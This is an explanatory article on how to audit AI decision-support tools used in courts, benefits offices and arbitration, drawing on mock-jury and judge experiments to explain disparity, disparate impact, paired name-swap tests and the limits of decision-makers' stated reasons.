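# Auditing AI Decision Support in Courts, Benefits Offices and Dispute Resolution with Methods from Jury and Sentencing Research

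## What an audit of a legal AI tool tries to measure

AI decision support is software that scores, recommends, summarises or drafts for a person who makes or signs a legal decision. An audit is a planned test of whether the software's output, or what people decide with its help, depends on things that should make no legal difference. Psychologists, criminologists and economists have run tests like this on jurors and judges for decades. Many of their methods also work on software, because a researcher can give it the same written case they would give a mock juror.

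The software is used in three settings. Courts decide on bail, guilt, sentences and civil claims. Benefits offices decide who receives public money, such as unemployment insurance, and hear appeals from people they turned down. In private dispute resolution, the parties agree to have someone outside the courts handle their dispute. In arbitration, that person's ruling, called the award, normally binds them.

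Some tools produce a risk score, which estimates how likely an event is. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), describes the Public Safety Assessment, which turns nine factors into a score that US courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Other tools recommend an outcome. The American Arbitration Association announced one for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It drafts a recommended award for a human arbitrator to review, according to an American Arbitration Association fact sheet (2025), but it had not yet issued its first award by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Other tools summarize cases, such as the one Singapore Courts have given the magistrates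 of their Small Claims Tribunals to condense the facts. Some tools draft the whole decision. Nevada's employment department is introducing a Google system that writes rulings on unemployment appeals, and a human referee must sign each one, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

These labels overlap, and one product can do several jobs. Los Angeles County Superior Court is trying out a tool from the startup Learned Hand that gives selected judges summaries, research, analysis and drafting help, according to the Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool to help judges* (2026). Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, distinguish more broadly between predictive AI, which makes forecasts from past data, and generative AI, which writes text. The term "AI" fits much of the predictive group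 only loosely. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk instruments in use rest on older actuarial statistics, and they could identify only one real application of advanced machine learning.

The form of a tool's output limits what an auditor can count. A score is a number, and a recommendation or draft ruling contains an outcome. A summary contains neither, so the auditor has to examine which facts it leaves out or what people decide after reading it.

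### How many judges use AI

Surveys published in 2026 suggest that most US federal judges have tried AI at work and that few rely on it. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 judges from a population of 1,738. Of the 112 who answered, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used one. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, well ahead of document review, which came second.

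Based on replies from 112 judges, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of judges who have used AI runs from roughly 53% to 71%. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance in who was sampled, and about 95 of every 100 intervals computed this way would contain the true value. It doesn't allow for who chose to reply, which matters more here because 390 judges did not. The share in the full sample would be 14% if none of those 390 had ever used AI and 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the interval alone understates the survey's uncertainty.

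State courts look similar, except in the tools people use. *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) reports a Thomson Reuters Institute survey of 116 state and local judges and court staff. About half of the judges and law clerks used AI for legal research, but only just over 10% of all respondents said that their court had built AI into its operations. People mostly used public chatbots such as ChatGPT, whereas the federal judges leaned towards specialist legal products. A consultant at the National Center for State Courts told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that adoption "is real, but it's early". Judges do not always disclose their use of AI. In Brazil, where use has soared, only 5.5% of judges systematically do so, according to National Council of Justice figures reported in Motta's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (2026). An auditor who starts from a court's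 list of purchased software will probably miss much of its judges' AI use.

### Legal and extralegal factors

A legal factor is a feature of a case that may properly affect the outcome, such as the seriousness of the offence at sentencing or the reason for a dismissal in an unemployment claim. An extralegal factor is one that should not affect the outcome under the governing law. The standard example is a defendant's race, but there are less obviously troubling ones, such as how tired the judge is.

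Whether a fact may legally affect a decision depends on the question being decided. In many legal systems, a judge may treat sincere remorse as a reason for a lighter sentence. A jury deciding whether the same defendant committed the crime may not count remorse in the defendant's favour, because the definition of the offence does not include being sorry afterwards, though an apology can be evidence of guilt. A sentencing tool that recommends a shorter term for a remorseful defendant may therefore be working properly, but a tool that weighs evidence of guilt would be faulty if it favoured the defendant for the same reason. The auditor has to settle the legal question before choosing which detail to vary.

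Whether sympathy should influence a decision is a harder question. In an April 2026 lecture, the law professor Eric Posner described an experiment in which human judges decided a war crimes case with either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant. The defendant's attributes swayed the judges at the margins but did not affect the decisions of AI models given the case, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of the lecture. Posner was not sure this made the models better judges. He pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. An experiment can measure how far a decision moved when the sympathetic details changed, but calling that movement an error requires a legal argument about what should count.

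### Disparity, disparate treatment, disparate impact and inconsistency

People often use "bias" for four different things, and an invented example helps to separate them. Suppose a benefits office runs 200 claims through a tool that recommends approval or refusal. Half the claimants belong to Group A and half to Group B, and the law protects both groups from discrimination. Suppose also that the auditor knows the reason for every refusal, which never happens in practice.

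| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimants | 100 | 100 |
| Refused: not entitled under the statute | 20 | 20 |
| Refused: entitled, but had two or more employers last year | 10 | 25 |
| Refused: entitled, but the file records membership of Group B | 0 | 5 |
| Approved | 70 | 50 |

The disparity is 20 percentage points, the difference between 70% and 50%. A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause, and does not by itself show whether anyone has been wronged.

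Five of those points come from disparate treatment, which means deciding a case differently because of a protected trait. If you change the recorded group from B to A in those five files, and nothing else, the recommendation changes to approval.

The remaining 15 points come from the rule about employers. It mentions no group and applies to everyone, but it catches 25 people in Group B and 10 in Group A. This is called disparate impact, which occurs when a rule or tool that is neutral on its face burdens one group more without adequate justification. A justification is hard to see here, since all 35 people caught by the rule are entitled to the money.

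Deleting the group field from the files would end the disparate treatment but leave the employer rule unchanged. The number of employers is a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait. Real tools have the same problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that risk instruments typically use age, but not race, as a predictor, and that in US criminal data Black defendants tend to be younger than white ones.

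Inconsistency is unwanted variation in the outcomes of similar cases, whether or not it favours any group. Suppose one officer accepts all 200 recommendations, approving 70 people in Group A and 50 in Group B. A second officer, given the same files and recommendations, approves the same number in each group but not the same people. In each group, she refuses six people he approved and approves six he refused. The disparity is still 20 points, but the outcome for 24 claimants depended on which officer handled their file. Comparing group averages would not reveal this inconsistency.

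Real records don't include the column of reasons, so researchers often use regression, a statistical method for estimating how an outcome differs with one feature, such as group, while holding other recorded features constant. In the example, among entitled claimants with a single employer, the tool approved all 70 from Group A and 50 of the 55 from Group B. Regression makes this kind of like-for-like comparison across many features at once. But holding the number of employers constant can mislead here, because it hides the claimants whom the employer rule shut out.

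### The tool, the person, and the person using the tool

Courts that allow AI generally insist that a human still decides. In October 2026, the judiciary of England and Wales undertook to use AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making" in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In February 2026, a US federal appeals court commented on a trial judge who had spoken to a newspaper about using AI, and quoted a senator's warning that it "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", as The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*. Testing the software will not show whether the person really does decide. An audit can therefore examine the tool alone, the person alone, or the person using the tool.

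An auditor can examine the tool alone with a paired test, running the same case file through it twice and changing only one extralegal detail, such as the claimant's name. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a forecast of rearrest has a fairly clear benchmark, whereas the correctness of a legal opinion or the right size of a damages award is very hard to measure. A paired test avoids this problem because the auditor can know that the claimant's name should not change the award without knowing what the right award is.

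Researchers have long used vignette experiments and records studies to examine how people decide on their own. In a vignette experiment, people decide a written case whose details vary at random. A records study is a statistical analysis of decisions already made in real cases. To examine how people decide with the tool, researchers need to compare decisions made with its output and without it.

A fair tool used by fair officials can still produce unfair decisions. In another hypothetical benefits office, the tool on its own recommends approving 60 of 100 claimants in each group, and the officers, working without it, also approve 60 of 100 in each. Both would pass an audit for disparity. When the officers begin to see the tool's recommendations, they accept every approval but review the 40 refusals in each group, reversing 10 for Group A and 2 for Group B. The final count is 70 approvals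 for Group A and 62 for Group B. Separate audits of the tool and the officers would miss this gap because it arises when the officers review the tool's refusals.

Conversely, if everybody ignores a tool's advice, that advice does no harm even when the tool has a large disparity, and no good even when the tool is accurate. This is plausible because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often override the tools and that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

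Part of the reason is that people and software work from different information. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the tool's prediction is f(X), where X stands for recorded characteristics such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is what a judge can observe but the data do not contain, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise from weak or irrelevant cues, such as fatigue. The functions f and g are the different ways the tool and the judge turn information into a forecast. A paired test varies something in X and so reveals something about f. It cannot show whether a judge who overrides the score is acting on U, which might improve the decision, or on ε, which would not. The two can look the same from outside the courtroom. Even a perfect forecast would not settle the decision, because a judge may also weigh deterrence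 or retribution.

The cleanest way to measure how a tool affects decisions is an advice trial, an experiment that randomly gives or withholds the tool's output and compares the human decisions that follow. If officials chose when to use the tool, they might consult it only in difficult cases, and it would be hard to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the difficulty. If chance alone determines which cases get the tool, and there are enough cases, the two groups should be alike on average in everything except the tool, including features that nobody recorded.

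Such a trial shows whether decisions changed, but it can be much harder to establish whether they improved, particularly with bail. A defendant who stays in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether the detention was necessary. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The outcome needed to check a decision is visible only for some people, in this case those the judge released.

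## How mock-jury and judge experiments detect extralegal influence in people

A vignette experiment avoids the selective labels problem because, as in a paired test, researchers don't need to know the right decision. If people convict a Black defendant more often than a White one on otherwise identical files, race has probably changed some of the verdicts.

### One case, several versions

The simplest design uses two versions of one case. The psychologists Sommers and Ellsworth published experiments of this kind in 2000 and 2001 with mock jurors, people who decide a made-up trial as if they were on the jury. Sommers later explained in *The Jury Expert* that each trial summary had one version with a White defendant and one with a Black defendant, with the same facts in both.

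Researchers randomly assign the version each participant reads, as in an advice trial, so a large gap in convictions probably comes from the detail they changed. They usually call a gap statistically significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the detail has no effect. In most designs, each participant reads only one version, because someone who reads both will notice what changed and can guess what the study is about.

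A factorial design varies several details at once and uses every combination of them. Fraser and colleagues (2023), in *Mock-Jurors' Judgements in a Sexual Assault Case*, gave 752 mock jurors a trial transcript with 24 versions (2 × 2 × 2 × 3), which varied the defendant's race (Black or White), the defendant's occupation, the number of accusers (one or five) and the delay before the complaint (5, 20 or 35 years). Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), who later gave the same materials to AI models in *LLMs as Jurors*, report that the defendant was either a landscaper or a dentist and that the transcript was eight pages long, with witness testimony, opening and closing statements and jury instructions.

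Only about 31 people read each version, too few for a useful comparison between any two. But the researchers could test race by comparing the about 376 people who read about a Black defendant with the about 376 who read about a White one, because the other three details were balanced across the two groups. They could then use the same 752 people to test occupation, accusers and delay.

A factorial design can also reveal an interaction, where the effect of one detail depends on another. For example, race might matter when there is one accuser but not when there are five. Interactions are harder to detect because the researcher has to compare two differences, each estimated from half the sample. When each detail has two versions, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

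Fraser and colleagues' participants convicted 49% of the time. They were more likely to convict when the defendant was White and when there were five accusers, while occupation and delay had no robust effect. Race and occupation should not matter to guilt, so the race effect is evidence of extralegal influence. The effect of having five accusers may not be, because several independent accusations can properly count as evidence where the rules allow the jury to hear them.

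### Close cases and unnoticed details

An extralegal detail can change a decision only if the decision could go either way. Suppose a detail multiplies the odds of conviction by 1.5, where the odds are the probability of conviction divided by the probability of acquittal. A conviction rate that would be 50% without the detail rises to 60%, while a rate that would be 95% rises only to 96.6%. Researchers need just under 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the first change, and around 2,400 per group for the second.

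A researcher who pilots a case and finds that nearly everyone convicts should therefore weaken the prosecution's evidence before starting the experiment. Fraser and colleagues' 49% is close to ideal. But the results then describe close cases, so a 10-point race effect in an evenly balanced case does not mean that race decides the verdict in one in ten ordinary prosecutions, many of which may not be close.

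Participants also have to notice the detail that researchers vary. Researchers test this with a manipulation check, a question about that detail at the end. In *Diverging Decisions?* (Burd, Hans and colleagues, 2025), 267 people decided a defamation claim by a maid whose former employer had implied that she stole a piece of jewellery, which later turned up in his home. The researchers signalled her race only through her name, Latoya Jackson or Jennifer Becker. When asked to identify the plaintiff's race, 118 participants (44%) failed the check.

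The plaintiff's name made no significant difference to verdicts or damages, but that result is hard to interpret because so many people missed the racial signal. If a name affects only those who notice the race it signals, a 10-point effect among them would shrink to less than 6 points across the whole sample, and 267 people are too few to detect that reliably. Burd and colleagues kept everyone who failed the check in the analysis, and accounting for the failures did not change the results. The failure rate was 48% for the White plaintiff and 40% for the Black one, a gap that chance could explain. Even so, dropping those people could have undone the balance that random assignment created if different kinds of people failed in each group.

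### Defendant race in mock juries

Experiments on race have produced mixed results, so researchers pool them in a meta-analysis, which averages the effects across many studies. Mitchell, Haw and colleagues (2005), in *Racial bias in mock juror decision-making*, noted that two earlier meta-analyses had reached conflicting results. They defined bias as harsher treatment of defendants from a different racial group than the juror's own. This definition can detect bias that a simple comparison of Black and White defendants misses, because the effects can cancel out if Black and White jurors each favour their own group.

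Mitchell and colleagues analyzed 34 studies with 7,397 participants, according to the review *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*. Hunt (2015), in *Race, Ethnicity, and Culture in Jury Decision Making*, reports that the effect on verdicts was d = 0.09, where d is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread. One can convert d into conviction rates with the standard approximation ln(OR) = πd/√3, where the odds ratio, OR, is the odds of conviction in one group divided by the odds in the other. The table applies this conversion to Mitchell and colleagues' result and to a later meta-analysis by Devine and Caughlin (2014), whose figures also come from Hunt.

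| Comparison | d | Conviction rate, if the comparison group's is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defendant of another race, compared with the juror's own (Mitchell and colleagues) | 0.09 | 54% |
| White jurors: Latino defendant, compared with White (Devine and Caughlin) | 0.22 | 60% |
| Black jurors: White defendant, compared with Black (Devine and Caughlin) | 0.26 | 62% |
| White jurors: Black defendant, compared with White (Devine and Caughlin) | Not significant | – |

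Mitchell and colleagues found a larger effect on recommended sentences, d = 0.18. If sentences in a sample had a standard deviation of 20 months, that would be a difference of 3.6 months. Their 2017 correction is the better source for study-by-study numbers, because the original appendices had reversed signs for a number of studies and some wrong or missing values.

The effect was stronger when participants rated guilt on a scale instead of choosing a verdict, and when they received no judicial instructions. Real jurors receive instructions and have to choose a verdict, so an experiment that omits both may exaggerate the effect in court. Other defendant traits also matter, sometimes in combination. Hunt describes experiments in which bias against Latino defendants was greater when they came from poorer backgrounds, and Canadian experiments in which mock jurors were more likely to see an Aboriginal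 defendant as guilty than a White or Black one.

Hunt points out that many experiments include one condition meant to increase bias and another meant to reduce it, so a small average effect may combine a large bias in the first condition with no bias, or the opposite bias, in the second.

Some newer experiments have found the opposite of the traditional pattern. Mock jurors were harsher on the White defendant in Fraser and colleagues' study and in *Race, witness credibility, and jury deliberation in a simulated drug trafficking trial* (Shaw and colleagues, 2021). Shaw and colleagues had predicted bias against the Black defendant. They suggest that juries may examine police evidence more closely when the defendant is Black, and their participants did find government witnesses less credible in that condition. For sexual assault, Sun and colleagues mention other possible reasons, including stereotypes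 about who commits which crime and a tendency to punish wrongdoers from one's own group severely.

Participants may instead have been careful because they knew researchers were watching. Hunt thinks this may explain why White mock jurors show little bias against Black defendants in particular, since anti-Black racism is the kind they are most likely to think of. Elek and Hannaford-Agor (2014), in *Can Explicit Instructions Reduce Expressions of Implicit Bias?*, also failed to reproduce the usual race effect and considered whether participants had spontaneously corrected for bias. If participants suspect that a study is testing for racism, a null result is weak evidence about how people behave without that suspicion.

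### Random numbers and sentences

Some extralegal influences have nothing to do with the defendant. One is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, tested it on experienced legal professionals in three studies. In the first, participants received a demand for a particular sentence from an irrelevant source. In the second, the researchers told them the demand was random, and in the third, participants produced it themselves by throwing dice. In all three studies, the sentences they gave moved towards the demand.

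The demands shifted sentences by months. For the study with the openly random demand, The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* gives approximate average sentences of four months after a low number and six after a high one. A chapter titled *Anchoring effect* describes an earlier study by Englich and Mussweiler, in which trial judges averaged more than 15 years of experience. Those who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than the comparison group's, and even demands from non-experts influenced the judges.

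In studies of more than 600 trial judges in three countries, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie found that judges imposed shorter sentences when they worked in months than when they worked in years (*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*).

Anchoring can make decisions inconsistent without creating disparity between groups, if high and low numbers fall equally on every group. Software that shows a judge a recommended sentence also supplies an anchor, but the recommendation may contain useful information, so a judge who moves towards it isn't necessarily making a mistake. The dice experiment avoids this ambiguity because its number is random, so there is no good reason to follow it.

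### Sympathy and precedent among judges

Spamann and Klöhn (2016) ran the war crimes experiment that Posner described in his April 2026 lecture, and reported it in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. They gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal. Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment on AI models and describe the materials in detail in *Judge AI*. The file came from the real case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief whom an international tribunal convicted of aiding war crimes and then cleared on appeal. The dispute was about whether prosecutors had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

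Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges received a real precedent that required prosecutors to prove specific direction, which favoured reversing the conviction. The other half received one that required no such proof, which favoured upholding the conviction. Separately, the defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to run a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, an unrepentant Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

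The judges upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's, and the precedent had no detectable effect. The researchers had also surveyed law professors, who predicted that the precedent would matter more. But the sample was only 31 judges, according to the later accounts. In Posner and Saran's regression, which controls for the precedent, the gap is 35 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 61, so its direction is much more certain than its size. The small sample may also explain why the judges upheld Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversal than when it favoured upholding it.

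The experiment also cannot separate sympathy from, say, prejudice against Serbs, because the two defendants differed in nationality and post-war career as well as in remorse. And Posner and Saran note that a judge could arguably treat remorse as a sign that the defendant lacked criminal intent, which would make it legally relevant.

Two larger experiments give mixed evidence on whether the result holds up. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave 299 judges from seven countries an international criminal appeal and varied the precedent, the defendant and a suggested sentence. They could barely detect an effect of precedent, and estimated that it was smaller than those of the defendant's irrelevant attributes and the suggested sentence. But Klerman and Spamann (2024) found no evidence of a sympathy effect when 61 US federal judges spent 50 minutes on a car accident case. They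 had pre-registered the study, recording their plan in advance to make it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

A null result from 61 judges is weak evidence that there is no effect. If about half the judges rule each way, an experiment of that size would detect a true 20-point effect only about a third of the time. The kind of case may matter too, since a driver in an accident claim probably stirs weaker feelings than a man who mocks a war crimes court. Still, there is some evidence that sympathy affects rulings in ordinary disputes. In one vignette from *Heart Versus Head* (2015), by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, judges were more willing to cancel a credit-card debt when the money had paid for a sick relative's care than when it had paid for a spring break trip.

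Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges either. Holste and Spamann (2025) argue in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that large unexplained variation could come from legal or non-legal influences, so researchers also have to test the effect of the law directly. It would therefore be a mistake to blame the remaining variation in the judges' decisions on bias.

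### What judges leave out of their reasons

Spamann and Klöhn also asked the judges to explain their decisions in a short paragraph, and none mentioned the defendant's character. Posner and Saran found that 61% of the judges referred to precedent, which had no detectable effect on their decisions, and that none used the word "sympathy", despite the large gap between the two defendants.

An auditor who read only these explanations would have concluded that the judges were following the law. The judges may have left the word out without lying. Burd and colleagues review psychological research showing that people are often unaware of how they reached a decision and deny relying on bias when asked. Once people favour a verdict, they also tend to reinterpret the evidence to fit it, so the reasons they give afterwards can be sincere and still omit the deciding factor.

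An auditor cannot rule out extralegal influence just because a decision-maker's explanation cites only legally relevant factors. The auditor has to change the suspect detail and see whether the outcome changes. The same is true when software writes the explanation, because an explanation that never mentions a claimant's race doesn't show what the recommendation would have been for a claimant of another race.

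Explanations are still worth reading for other faults. In three of the 31 cases, a judge voted to reverse the conviction but gave reasons for upholding it. An auditor can catch this kind of mistake by reading a single file, without running an experiment.

Asking for reasons before the decision might do more good. Burd and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock judges who had to give reasons first were much less affected by emotion, while giving reasons afterwards did not help. They hoped early reasons would also reduce racial bias, but in their own experiment they found no measurable effect of the plaintiff's race for early reasons to reduce.

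Participants who answered four factual questions were much less likely to find for the plaintiff than those who simply gave a verdict. The plaintiff had to succeed on all four questions to win, and only 49% of participants who answered them agreed that the employer had acted with malice or reckless disregard. Comparing two decision-makers, human or software, is therefore misleading if one fills in a checklist and the other gives an overall verdict.

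### How far the results apply to real courts

Critics often object that many participants in these experiments are students. Whether this matters depends on whom the students represent. Burd and colleagues cite evidence that students and older adults make similar decisions as mock jurors, but students are poor substitutes for judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making?*, gave the war crimes appeal to 91 students at elite US law schools and got the opposite result from the one they got with judges. In Posner and Saran's regression, the students were 32 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent favoured reversal, while the defendant's identity changed that likelihood by about 1 point. A study of students alone would therefore have suggested that sympathy has little effect on people with legal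 training.

Another concern is that short written cases differ from real trials, which last days and let jurors watch witnesses in person. *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions*, a meta-analysis, describes more realistic studies that used trial videos about an hour long, with actors in a real courtroom. Many researchers still use transcripts because such videos are expensive and slow to make. However, greater realism does not necessarily restore the traditional race effect. Shaw and colleagues showed a realistic audiovisual trial to 822 jury-eligible people who were not students, and still found fewer convictions of the Black defendant.

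Their study also included deliberation, which most vignette experiments leave out. The gap in convictions between the White and Black defendants grew after deliberation. The odds of convicting the White defendant were 1.54 times those of convicting the Black defendant in individuals' own verdicts, and 2.91 times in the verdicts that the 144 juries gave after discussion. If the Black defendant's conviction rate were 50%, the White defendant's would be 61% before deliberation and 74% afterwards.

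Some of that growth could be simple arithmetic. Suppose juries of five decide by majority vote without talking. If each juror has a 50% chance of voting to convict the Black defendant and a 61% chance of voting to convict the White one, the juries will convict the Black defendant 50% of the time and the White defendant about 70% of the time. That is an odds ratio of around 2.3, even though no juror changed their mind. Shaw and colleagues' groups were of similar size, averaging just under six people, so a larger gap between juries than between jurors doesn't show that discussion made anyone more biased.

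Other evidence on the effect of deliberation is mixed. Hunt describes experiments in which the bias towards death sentences for Black defendants grew stronger after mock jurors deliberated. She also describes a survey of jurors from real criminal trials in four metropolitan areas. Black jurors were initially less likely than White or Latino jurors to vote guilty when the defendant belonged to a minority, but this difference had disappeared by the end of deliberation. In a mock rape trial modelled on English procedure, *Juror characteristics on trial* found that jurors' empathy and past experience of sexual victimization were related to their verdicts only after discussion. An experiment on individuals can therefore miss influences that emerge during deliberation or overstate ones that fade.

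Mock jurors also know that nobody will go to prison. Their decisions can be compared with those of real juries, but Hunt found very little research on race and conviction rates in real trials outside death penalty cases. One study in El Paso, Texas, found no difference in conviction rates between Latino and White defendants, although juries with more Latino members gave White defendants harsher sentences. Two other studies found that juries with more White and Latino members were more likely to convict Black defendants. These findings roughly fit the laboratory pattern of leniency towards one's own group.

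Real civil trials show a clearer disparity than Burd and colleagues' experiment did. In an analysis of more than 9,000 Illinois jury trials that the researchers cite, Black litigants lost more often than White ones, and Black plaintiffs won smaller sums. Racial gaps evidently persist when the stakes are real. But Black and White litigants may bring different claims or have different lawyers, so the Illinois gap alone doesn't show that the jurors were responsible. The experiment avoided this problem because its mock plaintiffs differed only in name, but nearly half the participants missed what the name was supposed to convey.

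Experimental results match real court outcomes most closely in death penalty cases. Hunt reports that studies of real cases in several US states found death sentences most likely when the defendant was Black and the victim White, even after controlling for many features of the crime. Part of that pattern comes from prosecutors, who seek the death penalty more often in such cases. Experiments remove the prosecutor's choice by giving every mock juror the same capital case, and they also find death sentences most common for Black defendants with White victims.

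## How to build a paired test for an AI tool

Vignette experiments usually show each participant only one version of a case, but an auditor can run both versions through an AI tool that keeps no memory between runs. Subtracting one result from the other then cancels out everything the two versions have in common.

A paired test compares two versions of the same file, so it can be far more precise than a comparison of different cases. Suppose a tool recommends sentences, and its recommendations have a standard deviation of 20 months because some offences are much more serious than others. If 200 files carried names from one group and 200 different files carried names from another, the gap between the two averages would have a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance) of about 2 months. If the tool instead received both versions of the same 200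 files, the standard error could fall below 0.2 months.

The method comes from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers made-up job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The study was about teacher hiring, but most of its steps carry over to courts and benefits offices.

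### Choosing the files

Gaebler and colleagues started with 1,373 real applications to a Texas school district and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview, which they turned into text. A court or benefits office could use closed cases in the same way.

Made-up cases are easier to share, but they tend to be short, and a short file can exaggerate the effect of a name. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, asked models for advice on matters such as how much to offer for a car, and changed only the other person's name. The answers generally disadvantaged people whose names suggested they were Black or female. In most scenarios, the gaps disappeared when the prompt included a relevant number, such as the car's estimated value. A test file that leaves out the sentencing guideline range might therefore show a bias that would not appear in real use, where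 the tool is given the range.

The auditor then removes any file in which the trait legitimately matters. Sex can matter to a claim for maternity benefits, and race to a claim that an employer discriminated. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used only questions whose correct answer did not depend on the user's race or gender. A lawyer should make this check before anyone runs the tool, because people who have seen an awkward result may be tempted to find a legal excuse for it.

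The remaining files should resemble the tool's normal workload. An auditor who adds close cases should report the results for those cases separately. The answers the tool can give should match the options in the real decision. *AgentFairBench* (2026) made models choose whether to escalate a patient's case, and a clinician objected that triage assigns priorities and doesn't reject anyone.

### Signalling the trait

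Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed the name, title and pronouns wherever these appeared, gave every applicant a college from the same short list, and removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Legal files need the same care, because a defendant's name may appear in a police report, an email address and a witness statement.

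To check the manipulation, they then asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. The answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time in most cases. A name is only one possible signal of identity, and every signal has its own weakness.

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit label | A note that the claimant is a Black man | May prompt unusually careful answers |
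| Name | Tyrone | Can also suggest social class or foreignness |
| Dialect | "I done had" instead of "I have had" | Also changes formality and reading level, and may suggest region or class |
| Biography | Earlier conversations with the person, or details such as a college | Can also change the topic, length and apparent merits of the file |

Tonneau and colleagues compared labels, names, dialect and past conversations as signals of a user's identity in 14.8 million prompts that asked three models for medical, salary or legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice type, Black users appeared to get better outcomes than White users with one signal and worse outcomes with another. The direction of the gap found with a single signal differed from the majority result 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority result is not necessarily right, but the results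 vary too much between signals for an auditor to treat the effect of one signal as the effect of race in general.

One reason for the disagreement is that models don't always connect a signal with the intended group. GPT-5.2 identified users as Black 99.3% of the time when given an explicit label, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time when given a name, depending on the list of names. The models in Gaebler and colleagues' audit did much better with names, perhaps because they saw surnames as well as first names. Tonneau and colleagues also let the models answer "unknown".

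A signal can affect a model's answers even when it fails this check. The model OLMo-2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger disparities in its answers than in those of the other two models. Explicit labels can also reveal bias. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that calling someone a dialect speaker increased bias more than having them write in dialect.

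It makes sense to test signals that appear in the tool's real files, one signal at a time. An unemployment appeal usually contains a name and the claimant's own account of losing the job, so an auditor could change the name in one test and the dialect in another. Rewriting an account in dialect can easily change its facts, so someone fluent in the dialect should check the result.

### What changing names can miss

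Gaebler and colleagues first compared a model's ratings of the real applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating of 5 more often than White applicants, but White applicants were more likely to receive at least a 4. The estimates were imprecise, and the groups may have differed in their qualifications.

The paired test gave a clearer answer. Most of the eight models rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones, on otherwise matching applications. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes a later version with 11 models and reports that the gaps were often just a few percentage points. That version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that developers' attempts to correct bias may have caused the gaps. Salinas and colleagues found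 disparities in the opposite direction on different tasks, so an audit of a hiring tool can't show that a bail tool is unbiased, even if both use the same model.

A name test also misses anything the tool infers from the rest of the file. If a tool deletes names and pronouns before the file reaches the model, changing the name can't affect the result, so the tool will pass. When Gaebler and colleagues removed these details and other obvious signs of identity, the differences in selection rates between groups barely changed. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text. Court files often contain stronger proxies, such as postcodes and arrest histories, which researchers can study in records of past cases.

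### Running the tool that officials use

The auditor should test the whole product, with its instructions, documents, settings and cut-offs, not just the language model inside it. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 24 configurations of 17 models on descriptions of patients in pain. A White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) similarly concludes that employers need to validate a model and its decision rule together for each type of job.

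Each version needs a fresh session, and the two versions should alternate so that a change in the service halfway through affects both equally. The auditor should save every reply, including any in the wrong format. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to make investment decisions about start-ups and got 251 badly formatted replies out of 248,400. In one model's run, the badly formatted replies were concentrated in particular groups of founders and times of day, so throwing them out would have biased the result.

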